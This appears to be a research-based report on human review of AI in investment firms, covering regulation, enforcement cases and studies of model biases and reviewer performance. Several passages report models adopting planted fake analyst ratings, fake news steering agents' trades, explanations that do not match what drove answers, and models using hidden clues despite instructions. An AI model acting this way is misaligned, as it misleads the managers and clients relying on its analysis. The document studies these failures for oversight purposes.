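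Canada's securities regulators start from the adviser's duty to ensure that an investment is suitable. In Staff Notice 11-348, published in December 2024, they accept that AI can support a registered adviser's decisions. But they doubt that AI acting as the sole decision-maker could consistently meet the suitability requirement and produce the results clients need. The notice explains existing law and adds no requirements. Regulators could also change their view as models improve, because their doubt depends on the state of the technology.

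The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk management for consultation in November 2025. Under the draft, a financial institution would rate each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Human oversight is one of the controls that would vary with the rating. A bank could leave low-risk summaries largely unchecked and spend its reviewers' time on advice, but it would also have considerable freedom to decide what counts as low-risk.

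### The UK's named managers

UK regulation is more precise about who is responsible than about what they must do. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm is responsible for specified parts of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA's conduct rules also require less senior staff to act with "due skill, care and diligence", which applies to a portfolio manager who approves a trade as much as to one who proposes it.

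Mills found that no firm wanted to change this model of accountability, although many were considering how to comply with it as they automate more of their work. The review agrees that the regime still applies, but expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers. In non-binding advice to the FCA, it calls for "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves".

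In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules to AI. On 24 November, the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on AI agents for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

In that update, the FCA reminded firms that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms that offer such agents must work out which of their activities need FCA authorisation, and a product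 that needs none at launch may need it later as its abilities grow. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

An advantage of holding senior managers responsible, rather than whoever clicks "approve", is that senior managers control the reviewer's workload. If a portfolio manager has thirty suggestions to clear, a senior manager set or allowed that workload and can hire a second reviewer or cut the number of suggestions. A weakness is that the regime mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. The FCA has to find a breach and then show that the senior manager's steps were unreasonable, and neither is easy when the approval log looks complete.

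### MiFID II and the EU's AI Act

In the EU, a firm that gives investment advice through software has the same duties as one that uses only human advisers. MiFID II requires it to collect information about the client and recommend only suitable investments. A supporting regulation adds that the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". In a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA likewise held a firm's management body responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

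The rules on algorithmic trading are more specific about what people must do. While an investment firm's algorithms are sending orders, the trader in charge of them and a separate risk function must both monitor the activity in real time. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This makes a human on the loop a binding requirement. If ESMA is right that an order still counts as algorithmic trading when a trader authorises it, a firm that has traders approve its algorithms' orders must also provide this monitoring. These rules may not apply to fund managers licensed under the EU's separate fund laws.

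The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of a human reviewer's job, but mostly does not cover investment firms. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

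The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not investment advice or trading. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, a bank will therefore have to meet Article 14 for a model that scores a customer for a loan, but not for one that recommends the same customer a fund. Legislators had a reason for the difference, since a refused loan can exclude someone from housing, while a customer can refuse a recommended fund. But a retired client who follows bad pension advice could lose more than a borrower who is refused a loan.

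The Act generally requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. A legislature can therefore require independent second approval when it considers an error serious enough, but no comparable EU rule applies to large trades.

### How far could the SCHUFA ruling reach?

Under EU data protection law, it matters whether a human really makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An obvious way for firms to avoid the article was to have a person sign off on the computer's answer.

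The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that route on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender had refused her a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had reached the score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender decided whether to lend.

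The Court of Justice disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the borrower's legal protection. The lender could say that a person had made the decision and that it did not know how the score worked, and the agency could deny having made any decision even though it knew how the score worked.

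Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so the ruling does not cover a portfolio manager who accepts whatever a model suggests, although its reasoning would easily extend to that case. When a fund sells shares in a manufacturer, for example, the model has analysed a company, and the sale has no legal effect on any identifiable person.

In wealth management, suppose a software supplier gives each of an adviser's clients a risk score based on their age, income and answers to a questionnaire, and the adviser refuses riskier products to anyone who scores below 40. If the adviser almost never departs from the score, the supplier's calculation could count as the decision, provided that the refusal affects the client significantly enough. A recommendation to buy a fund is a weaker case because the client can decline it. A discretionary account, where the adviser trades without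 asking, falls between the two because the client can't decline a particular trade, but a single trade may not affect them seriously.

These extensions are inferences from a judgment about credit. The court also did not specify how often a recipient must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. If the adviser follows the score for 290 of the 300 clients, the adviser might be accepting it blindly, or the score might be good. Whether this counts as drawing strongly on the score would probably depend on whether the adviser looks at other information and could explain the ten exceptions.

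Where Article 22 applies, a firm may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, or to which the client has explicitly consented, but the client can then ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK put a similar test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

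### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Even if no rule requires a person to approve the trades a firm's AI makes, the firm can create that obligation by promising that someone will. If it breaks a promise made in a client's contract, the client can sue for breach. If it made the promise in marketing or a regulatory filing, the regulator can treat the promise as a false statement.

The SEC brought its first cases against investment advisers over false AI claims in March 2024. Delphia had said between 2019 and 2023 that it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and claimed to offer AI-driven forecasts that it could not support. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings. In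 October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, as well as its owner and a board member, over nearly $4 million raised with false claims about an AI trading platform.

A case outside finance is closer to the approval commitment because it concerned how much human work lay behind an AI system. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by claiming that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when people had intervened in the vast majority of them. An investment firm would be more tempted to exaggerate its human involvement than to hide it, as Presto did.

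The same law covers exaggeration in either direction. The Advisers Act prohibits misleading clients even through carelessness, so the SEC need not prove intent to deceive. A separate rule extends the prohibition to statements made to fund investors. The SEC's marketing rule also bars an adviser from advertising a material fact unless the adviser reasonably believes it could substantiate that fact on demand. A firm that advertises "a person makes every investment decision" should therefore expect to produce evidence, and a log showing thirty approvals in ten minutes would be weak evidence.

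A promise in an internal policy can also bind the firm, because US advisers must adopt written compliance procedures and implement them. The SEC penalises firms that fail to do so. On the day it released its 2027 priorities, it reached a $175,000 settlement with an adviser that had not implemented its own programme against identity theft, according to Hunter. That case arose under a specific identity theft rule, but compliance officers will recognise the reasoning that a firm must follow its own procedures. If the firm's manual says that a second person approves every order above $10 million, and nobody did so for the manufacturer sale, the firm has a compliance problem even if the sale made money.

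Enforcement is likely to work best for the narrowest promises because they are the easiest to disprove. An engineer can disprove "Our AI cannot place trades" by finding an active trading permission, and a single order that skipped approval is enough to disprove "A person approves every trade." "A person makes every decision" is harder to disprove, since the manager can always say they agreed with the model. Phrases such as "appropriate human oversight" are harder still, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer them. Penalties for false claims may therefore lead firms to make vaguer promises as well as more accurate ones.

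### Presence and effective review

A rule can require a person to be present, or require that person's review to be good enough to catch mistakes. The table sorts the main rules and guidance by this distinction.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it asks of human review |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's 2026 and 2027 reports | No | Consider where to place a person; settle who can shut an agent down |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes | A principal reviews transactions within a reasonably designed system |
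| US advisers' fiduciary duty | Yes | Reasonable investigation, without specifying that a person does it |
| Hong Kong circular | Guidance, with weight in licensing | A person checks facts before output reaches a client |
| UK conduct rules | Yes | Staff act with skill, care and diligence |
| MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading | Yes, for firms they cover | A trader and a risk function monitor in real time |
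| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes once in effect, but not for investment advice or trading | Competent overseers who can resist automation bias and override the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions about individuals | Meaningful involvement by someone able to change the decision |

In its reports, FINRA asks for little more than a human's presence. The EU's trading rules largely set the same standard, since a trader can watch a screen all day without questioning whether the trades are wise. Those rules are meant to prevent disorderly markets, and someone who can quickly stop a runaway program may be enough for that.

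The AI Act and the GDPR state most explicitly that the reviewer must be able to reach a different answer, but neither applies to the sale of the manufacturer's shares. Hong Kong's regulator expects a real check, but only of facts and only before output reaches a client. The general duties of care in the US and UK do apply to the sale, and a twenty-second approval could breach them. However, they set no minimum review time, no acceptable rate of missed errors and no limit on how many suggestions one person may handle. A regulator trying to prove that the manager's review was inadequate would first have to establish which mistakes a competent reviewer should have caught.

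## What errors does the reviewer have to catch?

A reviewer can find a visible error, such as a wrong figure or date, by comparing the model's output with its source. A hidden error leaves nothing in the output to check, so the reviewer has to redo part of the work to find it.

The memo about the manufacturer could contain either kind of error. Suppose customers owed the manufacturer $200 million at the end of the previous quarter and $260 million at the end of this one, on sales of $300 million in each quarter. If the model wrote $290 million instead of $260 million, the portfolio manager could correct it from the balance sheet. But suppose the model copies the figure correctly. It then divides the amount owed by the quarter's sales and multiplies by 90 days, a standard estimate of how long customers take to pay, and finds that the time has risen from 60 days to 78.

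The manufacturer completed its acquisition in the last week of the quarter, so the smaller company added $60 million of unpaid bills but almost no sales. Without those bills, the estimate is still 60 days. The memo's numbers and arithmetic are correct, but the manufacturer's own customers are not paying any later.

### Steering a decision without trading access

An AI research assistant that cannot place orders still shapes most of what the manager reads. It selects the documents, omits some information, puts some points ahead of others and states its conclusions with more or less confidence.

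A single sentence in a retrieved document can change a model's recommendation. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 stock analysts' reports that each opened with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. They replaced that rating with a different, fake one, left the rest of the report unchanged and asked models for their own rating. GPT-5 gave the fake rating in 33.5% of cases, Claude 4 Sonnet in 35.9% and GPT-4 in 48.8%.

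Some of those matches could be coincidence, because a model might have disagreed with the analyst anyway. But when Hu and Zhao deleted the opening sentence, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so coincidence can explain well under half of its matches. The analysts were also optimistic, rating 72% of the companies bullish and 0.3% bearish. An assistant that relies on their reports may present that optimism to the manager as its own analysis.

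Outsiders can exploit this. The survey of trading agents by Ren and colleagues describes an experiment in which 69% of fake financial news items reached an agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

Ren and colleagues also cite a study of financial classification tasks in which models' explanations did not match the inputs that drove their answers. In another test on prediction-market questions, every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made this worse. If the memo gives the sale "high confidence", the manager learns little about whether selling is right.

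### Built-in preferences

A model can also favour certain investments because of its training, whatever evidence it receives. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested for this with 427 large US stocks and six models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 and a small Mistral model. For each stock, a separate model invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell. One reason to buy Microsoft was a rumoured quantum-computing product called "Azure Quantum Leap". Each reason came with a predicted price change of exactly 5%, so the evidence was balanced and any consistent choice had to come from the model being tested.

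The researchers asked each question ten times, shuffling the order of the reasons. They scored consistency by taking the difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers and dividing it by ten. A score of 1 means the model gave the same answer every time, while random answers would average about 0.25. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.96 on energy stocks, and GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 depending on the sector. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest.

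By itself, the last result shows only that the model gave more consistent answers about large companies. Lee and colleagues interpret it as a preference for those companies, but their score ignores whether the repeated answer was "buy" or "sell".

Lee and colleagues then strengthened the evidence against each model's preference. The models changed their answers almost every time when they saw only contrary evidence, but far less often when they saw a mixture, such as two reasons in favour and three against. In a separate test of investment styles, the supporting reasons predicted a 5% move and the opposing ones 15%, yet most models switched in fewer than 60% of cases. Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias. If the model in the manufacturer example had a firm negative view of the company, it might read the note about the acquisition and still recommend selling.

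These models are now old, and the test is hard to repeat on newer ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, could simply compare the predicted percentages. A follow-up, *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), investigates whether a change inside the model can move a measured preference towards a chosen target. An investment firm would need access to the model's internals to use such a method.

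In a more recent study, *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded live daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. Only 20 of Claude's 1,109 calls were "sell".

Buying was often right, so a bullish tendency is not always an error. The bigger problem for a reviewer is that the models tended to make the same errors. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.96, and Zhang calculates the effective number of independent opinions as 3 / (1 + 2ρ), which gives 1.03. A manager who asks two more models about a recommendation may therefore get almost no new information. Zhang's own calls were even more bullish than Claude's, with three sells in 833, so Zhang's review would not have offset the models'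 bullish tendency. Most of the stocks were in technology, and the results might differ for a broader fund.

A model with this tendency is more likely to miss a holding the fund should sell than to raise a false alarm about the manufacturer, and a miss is a hidden error.

A different bias could make the model too willing to sell. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI trading agents were more likely to sell an asset when they held it at a profit, even after controlling for their price expectations. Every model in the sample showed this bias, known as the disposition effect, which human investors also have. If the fund had bought the manufacturer's shares at $60, the $40 gain might influence the recommendation without appearing among its reasons.

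### Advice that ignores most of the client

Advice for individuals should reflect their whole situation. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) define "heuristic collapse" as a model reducing a decision with many relevant factors to one or two prominent ones. They created 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and other respects. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 divided each client's money among 20 investment products.

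To find out what drove the answers, Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict each allocation from the client's details. They measured the share of the prediction that came from each detail, then squared the shares and added them up. The result is 1 if a single detail determines the whole prediction, and close to 0 if many details contribute equally. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks, it was 0.78.

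Most of that came from the client's stated risk tolerance, which accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o and 55% for the full GPT-5.4. In general, clients who called themselves aggressive got shares and those who called themselves conservative got bonds, while income made little difference. A 70-year-old who needs the money soon and a 30-year-old with a secure salary could therefore get similar portfolios if both ticked "aggressive".

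An earlier study that Ross and Lo cite found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate, because a client's attitude to risk should matter. Ross and Lo reply that an adviser must also assess whether the client can afford losses. In their study, the clients' details varied independently of each other, unlike those of real people. They also did not test human advisers, who may rely heavily on the same questionnaire answer. The findings therefore show that the models used little of the information they had, but they do not show that a typical adviser would use more.

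When Ross and Lo required GPT-5.4 to search the web first, two other models judged its explanations to be better, including in how well they fitted the client, but its portfolios differed less between clients. An adviser who judged the advice by its explanation could therefore be more reassured by a less personal portfolio. Reading one recommendation would not reveal this, so the adviser would have to change the client's age or income, run the request again and see whether the allocation changed.

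### When a request for help removes the caveats

The wording of a request can also affect whether a model mentions weaknesses in the evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) defines causal caution as declining to infer a cause from correlation alone, and explaining why. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group. Okumura tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six business scenarios, each written as both an academic question and a request for practical advice. Each model answered each version ten times, for a total of 480 responses.

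In one scenario, companies had started using AI in their investment decisions and then earned better initial returns on the projects they approved. The models were asked either whether AI had improved the decisions (the academic version) or how to explain the expected benefits so that an investment committee would approve the use of AI (the practical version). Only one of the 40 practical responses was cautious. Across all six scenarios, 91.7% to 100% of academic responses were cautious, depending on the model, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones.

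Okumura attributes the drop to the models' tendency to be helpful, but the two versions also contained different information. The practical request about the investment committee left out the data on returns, so the model had no correlation to question. Only one of the six practical prompts repeated its statistic, and in that scenario 34 of 40 responses were cautious. That prompt was also the only one that asked how to judge the matter rather than how to carry out a plan, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The prompts were in Japanese, all six scenarios concerned the adoption of AI, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own.

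The follow-up test is more useful to a reviewer. Okumura asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", without suggesting what might be wrong. GPT 5.5 then became cautious in all 52 cases where it had not been cautious before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the four, did so in 40 of 56.

If the manager asks the model to "write the case for cutting this holding to 2.5%", the model may present slow payment as the cause of the larger total. Asking what else could have caused the increase takes a few seconds and might bring up the acquisition. The question helps only if the model has access to the note and the manager thinks to ask before approving the sale.

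### The right direction and the wrong size

Whether to sell and how much to sell are separate judgements, and a model can be much better at one than the other. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), the investment firm Elm Wealth reports the test from which it concluded that models take too much risk. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each played ten rounds of a game. In each round they saw 15 *Wall Street Journal* front pages published between 2008 and 2022, as if reading them a day before publication, with mentions of market moves removed. They could bet on US shares and government bonds rising or falling, and borrow to bet many times their wealth.

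Each model started with an imaginary $1 million and was told to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose entire financial wealth was at stake. The table shows the results and how often each model finished ahead of human players in about 200 separate sessions on Elm Wealth's website.

| Model | Bets in the right direction | Average bet on shares, as a multiple of wealth | Typical daily swing in wealth (standard deviation) | Average final wealth | Sessions in which it beat humans |
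|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | 10.8 | 33.3% | $2.59 million | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | 6.9 | 19.4% | $1.47 million | 63% |
| Grok | 48.8% | 11.9 | 34.8% | $0.97 million | 51% |
| Gemini | 42.3% | 11.7 | 38.5% | $0.49 million | 43% |

Claude made the most money, but its bets were still too large for the investor it was supposed to represent. Elm Wealth judged them with a rule called the Merton share, which sets the right volatility at the investor's Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility) divided by the investor's risk aversion. With a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, about what Claude achieved, and a risk aversion between 2 and 4, daily volatility should have been between 7.5% and 15%, but Claude's was 33.3%.

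Bets that are too large can lose money even when their average return is positive. An investor who loses 40% one day and gains 40% the next is down 16%. Wealth grows each day by roughly the average return minus half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Gemini's average daily return was 1%, but half its variance was 7.4%, so its wealth tended to shrink by about 6.4% a day.

A reviewer who checked only the direction of Claude's bets would have found most of them sensible and some impressive, but would have missed errors in their size. A bet of 10.8 times the investor's wealth would wipe out the account if prices moved 9.3% in the wrong direction. According to Elm Wealth, US shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. The screen showed the size of each bet, but a reviewer could recognise the error only by working out how much this investor could afford to lose.

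The 76% figure is a weak benchmark. The humans played with imaginary money, and those who faced the models bet an average of 30 times their wealth on shares and bonds combined, compared with about 19 times for Claude. Five professional traders in an earlier version of the game predicted market direction about as well as Claude and ChatGPT, and most of them sized their bets sensibly. The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket* concludes that humans and AI are both bad at sizing bets, so adding a human reviewer may not fix the problem.

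The models may also have recognised some of the days. Elm Wealth told them not to use market data and monitored their stated reasoning, but Ren and colleagues describe research in which models worked out hidden dates from small clues and recalled past market values despite instructions not to. Recognising the days would inflate the models' scores for direction without making the sizes any safer.

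The 2.5% target in the manufacturer example is worth checking separately. Ross and Lo found that 89% to 100% of the percentages their models chose without web search were multiples of five, which suggests the models were picking round numbers. Before looking at the model's target, the manager could choose one based on how likely the bad news is to be true and how much the fund would lose if it were.

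### Checking the manufacturer memo

A manager who compares the memo with the filing will find only the visible errors. The table lists some possible problems with the recommendation and what it would take to find each one.

| Possible problem | Visible or hidden? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The memo puts unpaid bills at $290 million | Visible | Comparing the figure with the balance sheet |
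| The acquisition explains the increase | Hidden, unless the memo cites the note | Recalculating without the acquired company's bills |
| The memo leaves out a large loan due in March | Hidden | Listing the main risks from the filing before reading the memo |
| The fund's profit on the shares influenced the model | Hidden | Removing the purchase price and asking again |
| A 2.5% holding is too small or too large | Hidden, although the number is on the page | Choosing a size independently |
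| The model rarely recommends selling | Hidden in any single memo | Counting its recommendations over several months |

Asking the model again takes little effort, but one repeat is weak evidence. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If the recommendation changes when the purchase price is removed, the manager needs to run each version several times to tell whether the change was due to the price or to chance. Switching models adds further variation. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that AI systems in trading contests made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

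Reading the filing first is the most thorough check for omissions, but it uses up much of the time a research assistant saves. A firm might reserve this check for large trades such as this one.

### Do better models leave harder errors?

As models improve, a reviewer should have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Better models and automatic checks are likely to remove wrong figures first, because a program can compare a figure with its source, while no such test exists for a missing risk. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may also look less carefully. This is a hypothesis, and none of these studies measured whether people found newer models' errors harder to catch.

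Results for more powerful models are mixed. In Elm Wealth's test, a more powerful version of Gemini got the direction right 55.3% of the time, up from 42.3%, but its typical daily swing rose from 38.5% to 53.3%. A reviewer who looked only at direction would have thought the model was much better. The stronger version of Claude, Opus 4.7, improved on both measures. Its average bet on shares fell to 5.2 times its wealth, and its daily swing of 19.5% was within the range that the Merton share gives for its higher Sharpe ratio. Ross and Lo found less heuristic collapse in GPT-5.4 than in the older GPT-4o, so a better model can also have fewer hidden errors.

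Ross and Lo, Okumura and Elm Wealth tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released others. The newer models may use more of a client's details or choose safer position sizes. A firm that switches to one would have to repeat the tests to find out, because it could not infer from a fall in the number of wrong figures that hidden errors had fallen too.

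## Do professionals catch a model's errors in experiments?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether portfolio managers or stock analysts catch the mistakes of a current language model. Such a test would give managers some correct memos and some with a known mistake, like the misread filing, then compare their decisions with those of managers working without AI. The nearest evidence comes from analysts whose data supplier added an AI tool, and from bankers and loan officers who used older models that predict whether a borrower will repay. Some of these people improved on the model's answers, while others did worse than if they had followed it.

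### Analysts with more research than they could use

In December 2023, the financial data supplier FactSet launched Mercury, a generative AI platform, at no extra cost to subscribers. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, treated the launch as a natural experiment, in which a real event changes conditions for some people but not others. They compared US analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. The sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024 and contains 46,853 entries, one for each company in each report.

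After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources than before, relative to the other reports. They also covered 24% more topics, used 21% more methods of analysis and were more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But the relative accuracy of their forecasts fell on average. The fall was mainly among analysts who covered complex sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day, and it was weak or absent among analysts with lighter workloads.

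Xue and colleagues tested whether poor information from the AI could explain the result. They trained a simple forecasting program on the signals in the reports, together with company data and other analysts' recent forecasts. The program's accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for the busiest analysts, so the reports still contained what a good forecast needed. The analysts had probably collected more information than they had time to weigh. A portfolio manager with thirty suggestions to review is in a similar position.

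The study does not measure how many errors analysts catch. Xue and colleagues had no record of Mercury's mistakes, and they could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the two groups changed over time, although the researchers adjusted for many differences between them.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) is more favourable to human review. In a live test of stock predictions, models repeatedly made mistakes in fetching data, interpreting accounts and calculating. Returns and accuracy both improved when the models had to follow a set analytical structure and people validated their output over several rounds, a much more thorough check than a quick approval. The paper attributes the gains to the structure and the checking together, so it is hard to say how much the people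 contributed.

The best-known evidence that analysts and machines do better together is a 2024 study by Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), the study found that AI beat most human analysts when the information was transparent but there was a lot of it, that humans kept an advantage when the task needed institutional knowledge, and that combining the two meaningfully reduced extreme errors. The researchers combined them by adding the analysts' forecasts to their model's input data, and the analysts never saw the model's answer. The study therefore supports pooling independent judgements. At an approval gate, the person sees the model's answer first, so the two judgements are not independent.

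### Bankers who saw a model's assessment

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank to judge personal loans as investments for the bank's customers. Each banker saw ten loans from a set of 24, rated each one's risk of default and recommended whether to invest in it. The banker then saw a machine-learning model's risk rating and could revise both answers. The model, which was not a language model, predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time. The bankers and the model had the same seven facts about each loan, including its size, its purpose and the borrower's income. Bankers could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

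The bankers moved towards the model's recommendations after seeing them, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the model's. On average, the bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than those of the model alone, a gap that could be due to chance. With so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a true loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. There is no sign that the bankers' independent judgement made the advice more accurate.

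The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. It involved 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 in banking and the rest in human resources. The bankers chose one applicant to lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier received 100 tokens, seen them grow to 300 and decided how many to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on those repayments.

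A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The table shows the average repayment per 100-token loan in the banking group.

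| Condition | Repaid by the applicants bankers chose | Repaid by the applicants the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | Not applicable |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The bankers did no better with AI than without it, and no better than if they had chosen at random. Across both professions, participants picked the applicant the model favored only about 55% of the time, even when it favored that applicant most strongly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because the researchers tested them only on the pool of applicants they had learned from.

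Human oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants followed the generic model, which discriminated, as often as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with the generic model they favoured men and chose Italians less often. These results combine lending and hiring decisions. Bankers who worked without AI did not discriminate by gender or nationality. The main analysis doesn't measure the generic model's effect on bankers separately, so it is unclear whether they resisted its bias better than recruiters did.

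Participants rejected much of the model's advice but still let its bias affect their decisions, because bias was not why they rejected it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper on the experiment, attributes the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it performs better. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. A portfolio manager could likewise turn down twelve of thirty suggestions because they dislike certain industries, and still approve the sale based on the misread filing.

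Participants who said they relied on the AI were not significantly more likely to follow its recommendations. In later interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

### Loan officers who improved on the model

In other lending studies, people improved on the algorithm's decisions. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's help. Lu explained the findings in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually right. The gains came from the few cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. They were most successful when they noticed that the factors behind its recommendation appeared to contradict each other.

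The researchers varied whether evaluators could see those factors. Seeing them barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more accurate. The evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who went on to default.

Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators need to be more selective when a model is more accurate, because more of the answers they might reverse are right. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 applications. An evaluator who reverses 20 of its answers at random will correct about two mistakes and introduce about 18, leaving about 74 right answers. An evaluator who reverses only five, four of which were mistakes, will leave 93.

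In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the 2024 loans of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then read its report, talked to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The researchers estimated that the officers' terms produced more profit on average than the model's terms would have. The difference varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

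Officers added more when they recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during peak hours or around public holidays, when they were probably tired. The study was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between loans could explain some of these patterns. It also leaves out the profit officers lost by rejecting good applicants, because it covers only approved loans.

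### Falling asleep at the wheel

A good model may make its reviewer less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops this theory formally and tests it with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. As an AI system improves, the person checking it has less reason to make an effort, because most checks will find nothing. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its reviewer, who expects mistakes, catches half of them. Five answers in every 100 will still be wrong. If the firm buys a model that is right 94% of the time and the reviewer stops looking, six will be wrong. Largely as the theory predicts, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one.

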